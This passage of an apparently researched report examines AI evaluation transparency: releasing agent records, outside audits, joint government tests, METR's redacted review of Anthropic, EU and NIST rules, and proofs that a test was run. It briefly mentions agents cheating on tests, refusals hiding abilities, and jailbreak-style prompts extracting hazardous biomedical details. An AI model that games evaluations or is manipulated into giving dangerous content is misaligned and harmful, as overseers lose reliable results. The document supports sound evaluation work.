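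### Privacy, dangerous content and effort

Agent records can contain private information. *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday online tasks, warns that its records may include screenshots, interaction logs and web traffic data. It uses invented user profiles and special test accounts, and says publishers should remove passwords and other secrets. This avoids exposing a real user's details, but a screenshot of a live website may still show another person's name or post, so someone has to check the files before release.

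Other records contain dangerous instructions. *BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether manipulative prompts can extract hazardous biomedical details from models, allows sensitive prompts and responses to be redacted but keeps the identifiers, labels and other harmless data. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the statistics, but they can't check whether a response was correctly marked as dangerous, which is often the most debatable part of such a test. Rollout Cards, the publication format described earlier, can at least mark which parts are missing.

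The objection about effort is weaker, since the responses already exist when a run ends and only need to be converted, checked and uploaded. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used patches of about 30 lines to make two agent programs save the main settings after each run. Regenerating lost results costs far more. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in their database with a mid-priced model would cost about $221,000, even if every test had just 1,000 short questions and no agents.

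Maintaining a shared database is a continuing expense, though, and individual evaluators may see little benefit in contributing. One incentive is visibility. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to display a score on the model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record, so readers can check the settings used to produce it.

### Releasing part of the data, or releasing it later

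Evaluators can choose from several levels of openness between publishing an average and publishing everything.

| What the team releases | What outsiders can check | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for each item, under code names | Averages, error bars, paired comparisons, items with odd results | Whether the questions and answer key are sound |
| Redacted transcripts | Also some of the agent's behaviour and the causes of failures | Whether the grader judged the hidden parts correctly |
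| Full records for approved researchers | Most of the evaluation | The public has to trust those researchers |
| Full records after a delay | Most of the evaluation, but late | Decisions that people made in the meantime |

The first option deserves wider use. It reveals no questions or answers. If the code names stay the same across models, it is also enough for the discrimination analysis in OpenEval and for paired comparisons between models. Teams with secret tests could publish such scores immediately and give a few outside experts the full records.

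Delayed release suits tests that their authors already plan to replace. The OpenEval paper accepts a fixed embargo as compatible with its position, along with private test sets and verified access. The team can publish a hash of the records on the first day to prove later that nobody edited them. The delay shouldn't be too long, because outsiders might have no way to test a model themselves once it is withdrawn. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was available from Anthropic for only about 14 months. Dangerous material, such as instructions for making a pathogen, can't follow this schedule because it remains dangerous after the benchmark is retired.

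## Independent tests, outside audits and official requirements

Giving approved researchers the full records helps only if they can use them to test the developer's claim. Reading the records is often not enough to do this, and researchers may also need access to the model, money for runs and permission to report what they find.

### What an outside evaluator needs

| Need | What can go wrong without it |
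|---|---|
| Exact model version, and which safeguards were active | The two teams test different systems, or refusals hide an ability |
| Prompts, scaffold, token cap and other settings | A difference in setup looks like a difference in the model |
| Enough usage | The evaluator makes too few attempts to detect a real disagreement |
| The developer's transcripts | The evaluator sees that two scores differ but can't find out why |
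| Test items and scoring rules | Both teams repeat the same faulty grading |
| Time | The evaluator runs only quick tests, with a scaffold that doesn't suit the model |
| Freedom to publish | Readers hear only about results that suit the developer |

Rate limits can tightly restrict an evaluation. Five attempts at each of 100 items, with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 25 billion tokens. An evaluator with an ordinary customer's rate limits would probably have to lower the cap, which could lower the model's score.

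UK AISI planned its tests in tiers because time is shortest before a release. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with more manual work take one to two weeks, and extensive probing by experts can take several weeks. The institute starts the slower work only if the quicker tests give worrying or surprising results, so an evaluation could end too early if the first tier is set up poorly.

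Evaluators also need skill and independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they should know how evaluations go wrong and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Access to staff and documents can help an evaluator form a well-informed opinion, but a second evaluator can't rerun that opinion the way they could rerun a repeatable test.

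Publication terms vary even between reviews by the same evaluator of the same developer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. If Anthropic had vetoed publication, the public might never have known the review existed. An evaluator should at least keep the right to announce that a review took place and that the developer blocked it.

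### Rerunning a test, inspecting its records and reviewing the process

Rerunning an evaluation shows whether its score recurs. Complete records can also reveal runs that the developer never published, and a review of the process could show why nobody reported them and whether the people who approved the model's release had seen them.

*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, part of METR's earlier work for Anthropic, assessed whether a February 2026 report contained enough evidence for its claims. The report relied on internal test suites, monitoring for signs of faster research and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other joint work, and it tried to mark every conclusion that depended on non-public material. These marks help readers tell which conclusions they can check themselves and which require trusting METR.

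*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides audits by what they examine. Model-level audits cover dangerous abilities and safeguards. System-level audits cover the surrounding controls, such as access rules, logging and the protection of model weights. Governance-level audits cover who can approve or stop a release. Findings about a model go out of date fastest because new models and new ways around safeguards keep appearing. Major releases are roughly 110 days apart, according to the paper. Findings about governance last longer but reveal little about whether a particular score is right.

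Most outside work so far has been at the model level, according to Gomez and colleagues. They propose that developers also appoint internal auditors who report to the board. These auditors could see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but outsiders have more reason to doubt their independence.

None of this certifies that a system is safe. In an early account of its methods, UK AISI wrote that the science was too immature for an independent evaluation to establish safety.

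### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have tested whether they get the same results from the same model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and a UK government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, announced the new name.

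The US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, testing Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They met weekly, recorded the settings and prompts they chose, and used two harnesses, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

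| Institute | GSM8K accuracy (%) | SQuAD2.0 score (%) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes had given the model eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The US and Singapore had used the same examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to how the software extracted answers and to limits on output length. After the correction, the US and Singaporean scores differed by 0.2 points. The UK's score was still 1.6 points below the US score, about two standard errors, so some difference in setup may have remained.

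On SQuAD2.0, by contrast, the scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts, and the US had spent extra time improving its own. There was no bug to fix, and none of the three scores was wrong. The network responded by reporting the spread of results across prompting strategies. It also discussed registering experiments in advance, which would have made clear from the start whether the teams meant to measure the same thing.

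Only the US ran the third test, which had questions in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the US team had written all its reasoning examples in English, which may have contributed to the gap. The members concluded that future tests should involve native speakers.

The second exercise, in February 2025, took up that problem. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants translated a common set of prompts into ten languages, tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, and had both people and a model grade the results. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the model grader varied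 between languages. A low safety score in one language could therefore partly reflect poor grading, so the model grader needs to be checked against human graders in each language.

The same nine members ran a third exercise, published in July 2025, which tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. Participants tested both open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They focused on the test method, including how to set up the agents, and did not try to rank the models.

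All three exercises were practice in testing. The US does not appear among the participants in the second and third. In separate work that could inform a release, the US and UK institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024, before the company released it. They examined its safeguards and its capabilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and published a joint report in November.

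The two institutes ran different tests. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, the US institute measured a success rate of 32.5%, against 35% for the best earlier model it tried, a difference of one challenge. On its own apprentice-level tasks, the UK institute measured 36%, against 29% for the best earlier model. Together, the institutes tested more than either could have alone in the time available, but without a shared set of tasks, neither could use its score to check the other's.

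### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR gained much deeper access in August 2026, when it began studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

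METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. One public basis for this conclusion is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores on the index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

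The public figures are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so the rest of METR's evidence matters, but readers can't see most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

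METR writes that, even with full access, its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read much of the redacted material, which had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report disagreements within METR's team. A second group of experts might therefore have reached a different estimate from the same data, and the public can't tell how large the difference might have been.

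Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, repeated this on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a UK parliamentary committee that had asked for the full text. White declined to supply it, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". Anthropic's argument has some force, because publication would worsen the problem METR was studying if details of Anthropic's methods sped up its competitors.

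The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day under the same title (2026). He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a broader case for publication. Cotra points out that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Financial auditors can check confidential accounts against agreed rules, but AI safety has no such rules yet, and outside experts can't help develop them without seeing the evidence. Mowshowitz would also have liked fewer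 redactions, but accepts them if the report could not have appeared otherwise.

METR needed confidential access to conclude that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration. It compared that report with a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

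The arrangement also left METR dependent on Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research before METR reached a conclusion. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens from the company. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

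A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could analyse the data without first seeing METR's estimate. The public would then learn whether the two teams agree. This would give competitors no more information than they have now, so Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is not an argument against it. It would not satisfy Cotra's objection, because other researchers still couldn't examine the methods.

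### What the EU and NIST documents say

No law gives outsiders a general right to repeat a developer's evaluations. The main official texts range from binding law to a draft of voluntary advice.

| Text | Status | Reproducibility and records | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Developers of the most powerful models must use standardised, up-to-date evaluation methods and document their tests | No general duty to use them, but the European Commission can appoint experts to test a model |
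| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary commitments, published in July 2025 | Evaluations must be reproducible; signatories keep documentation for at least ten years | Required by default, with exceptions |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft advice from the US standards agency | Evaluators should track results and share details of the evaluation | No requirement |
| The institutes' network guide | Advice, published in July 2026 | Evaluators should document each change to the test procedure and its effect | Written for them |

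The act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine companies that break them. The Code gives companies one way to show that they comply. Its requirements bind only companies that sign it. Other companies still have to obey the act but can show compliance in other ways.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if flaws in the test do not explain it, and external validity if it holds outside the test. It is reproducible if others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

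A signatory can meet this requirement by pointing to a successful reproduction by an independent party, or by giving the AI Office enough data, code and documentation. Using public interfaces and standard tools also counts as evidence. An evaluation can therefore count as reproducible under the Code even if the signatory does not publish its tests and the public cannot repeat them.

Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what a test looks like but are a weak check on the results. If an agent cheated in 10% of its attempts, five random transcripts would include no cheating 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

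The Code requires signatories to use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. It suggests that 20 working days may be enough for most evaluations. That is longer than the first two of UK AISI's tiers, but could be too short for a study with human users. After release, signatories also give some independent evaluators free access to the model. They promise not to train on those evaluators' tests without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing findings if the evaluators follow certain rules on security and disclosure.

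Gomez and colleagues explain that a separate commitment requires signatories to the Code to make someone responsible for assessing how well the company manages severe risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The Code lets companies choose internal or external auditors for this work.

NIST AI 800-2 gives guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. In February 2026, NIST (2026) described it as a draft recently released for public comment, and the network's July guide still linked to the initial draft. The guidance is voluntary, although a customer could require a developer to follow it in a contract.

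The network's guide builds on NIST's draft and uses three of its principles for test design: comparable results, realistic conditions and controlled costs. Under the guide, scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. This guidance would have been useful in the first joint exercise, where the SQuAD2.0 teams had not agreed how much to optimise their prompts. The guide also recommends that evaluators check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It leaves tests of agents to other documents, although these tests depend most on scaffolds and sandboxes.

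### Technical proof that a test was run

Outsiders could in principle check a technical proof that a particular model produced a particular score, rather than trust the developer or evaluator. One approach uses secure processors, which can run a program in a protected area of encrypted memory that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of the software it loaded.

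For an evaluation, the developer would load the encrypted weights and the evaluator would load the encrypted test items. The protected program would hash both, run the test and sign the score together with the hashes. Anyone could then check the signature with the chip maker's public key. Neither party would see the other's data, which would ease the conflict between keeping tests secret and keeping models secret.

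Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chip slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%, with almost no slowdown for larger models and longer inputs. They tested models that fit on a single chip, so the slowdown could be greater for a frontier model spread over many chips.

The security of this hardware is less certain. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the memory traffic of protected Intel and AMD servers and extract the keys that sign attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and chip makers generally don't claim to protect against such attacks. But a developer that wanted to fake a result would own the machine or rent it from a partner. The hardware would therefore need to be kept under inspection or in a building that neither side controls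 alone.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids reliance on the chip. It proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain output, without revealing anything about the secret inputs, which here are the model's weights. Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM (2024) produced such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, and the proof was less than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per answer, proving one answer to each of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions would take about 50 hours. For an agent that makes 100 model calls per item, proving a single attempt at one item would take about 25 hours. Frontier models are far larger, so secure hardware is more practical for now.

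Either method proves only that certain weights, code and inputs produced a certain output. The developer could still run the test many times and publish only one proof, unless it had to announce each run beforehand. It could also train a model on the test items and then give a valid proof of the high score. A proof would still be valid if the grader were faulty. To show that customers get the tested weights, the developer would need further attestations from the servers that answer their requests.

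Ag, entic evaluations are harder to verify because part of each attempt happens outside the model. A proof of the model's calculations would not show that the sandbox returned genuine command output. Secure hardware could cover the sandbox too, but not a live website the agent visits. Proofs would be most useful when the test is a fixed set of private questions that the evaluator has already checked, the grader is simple, and the main remaining doubt is which model answered.
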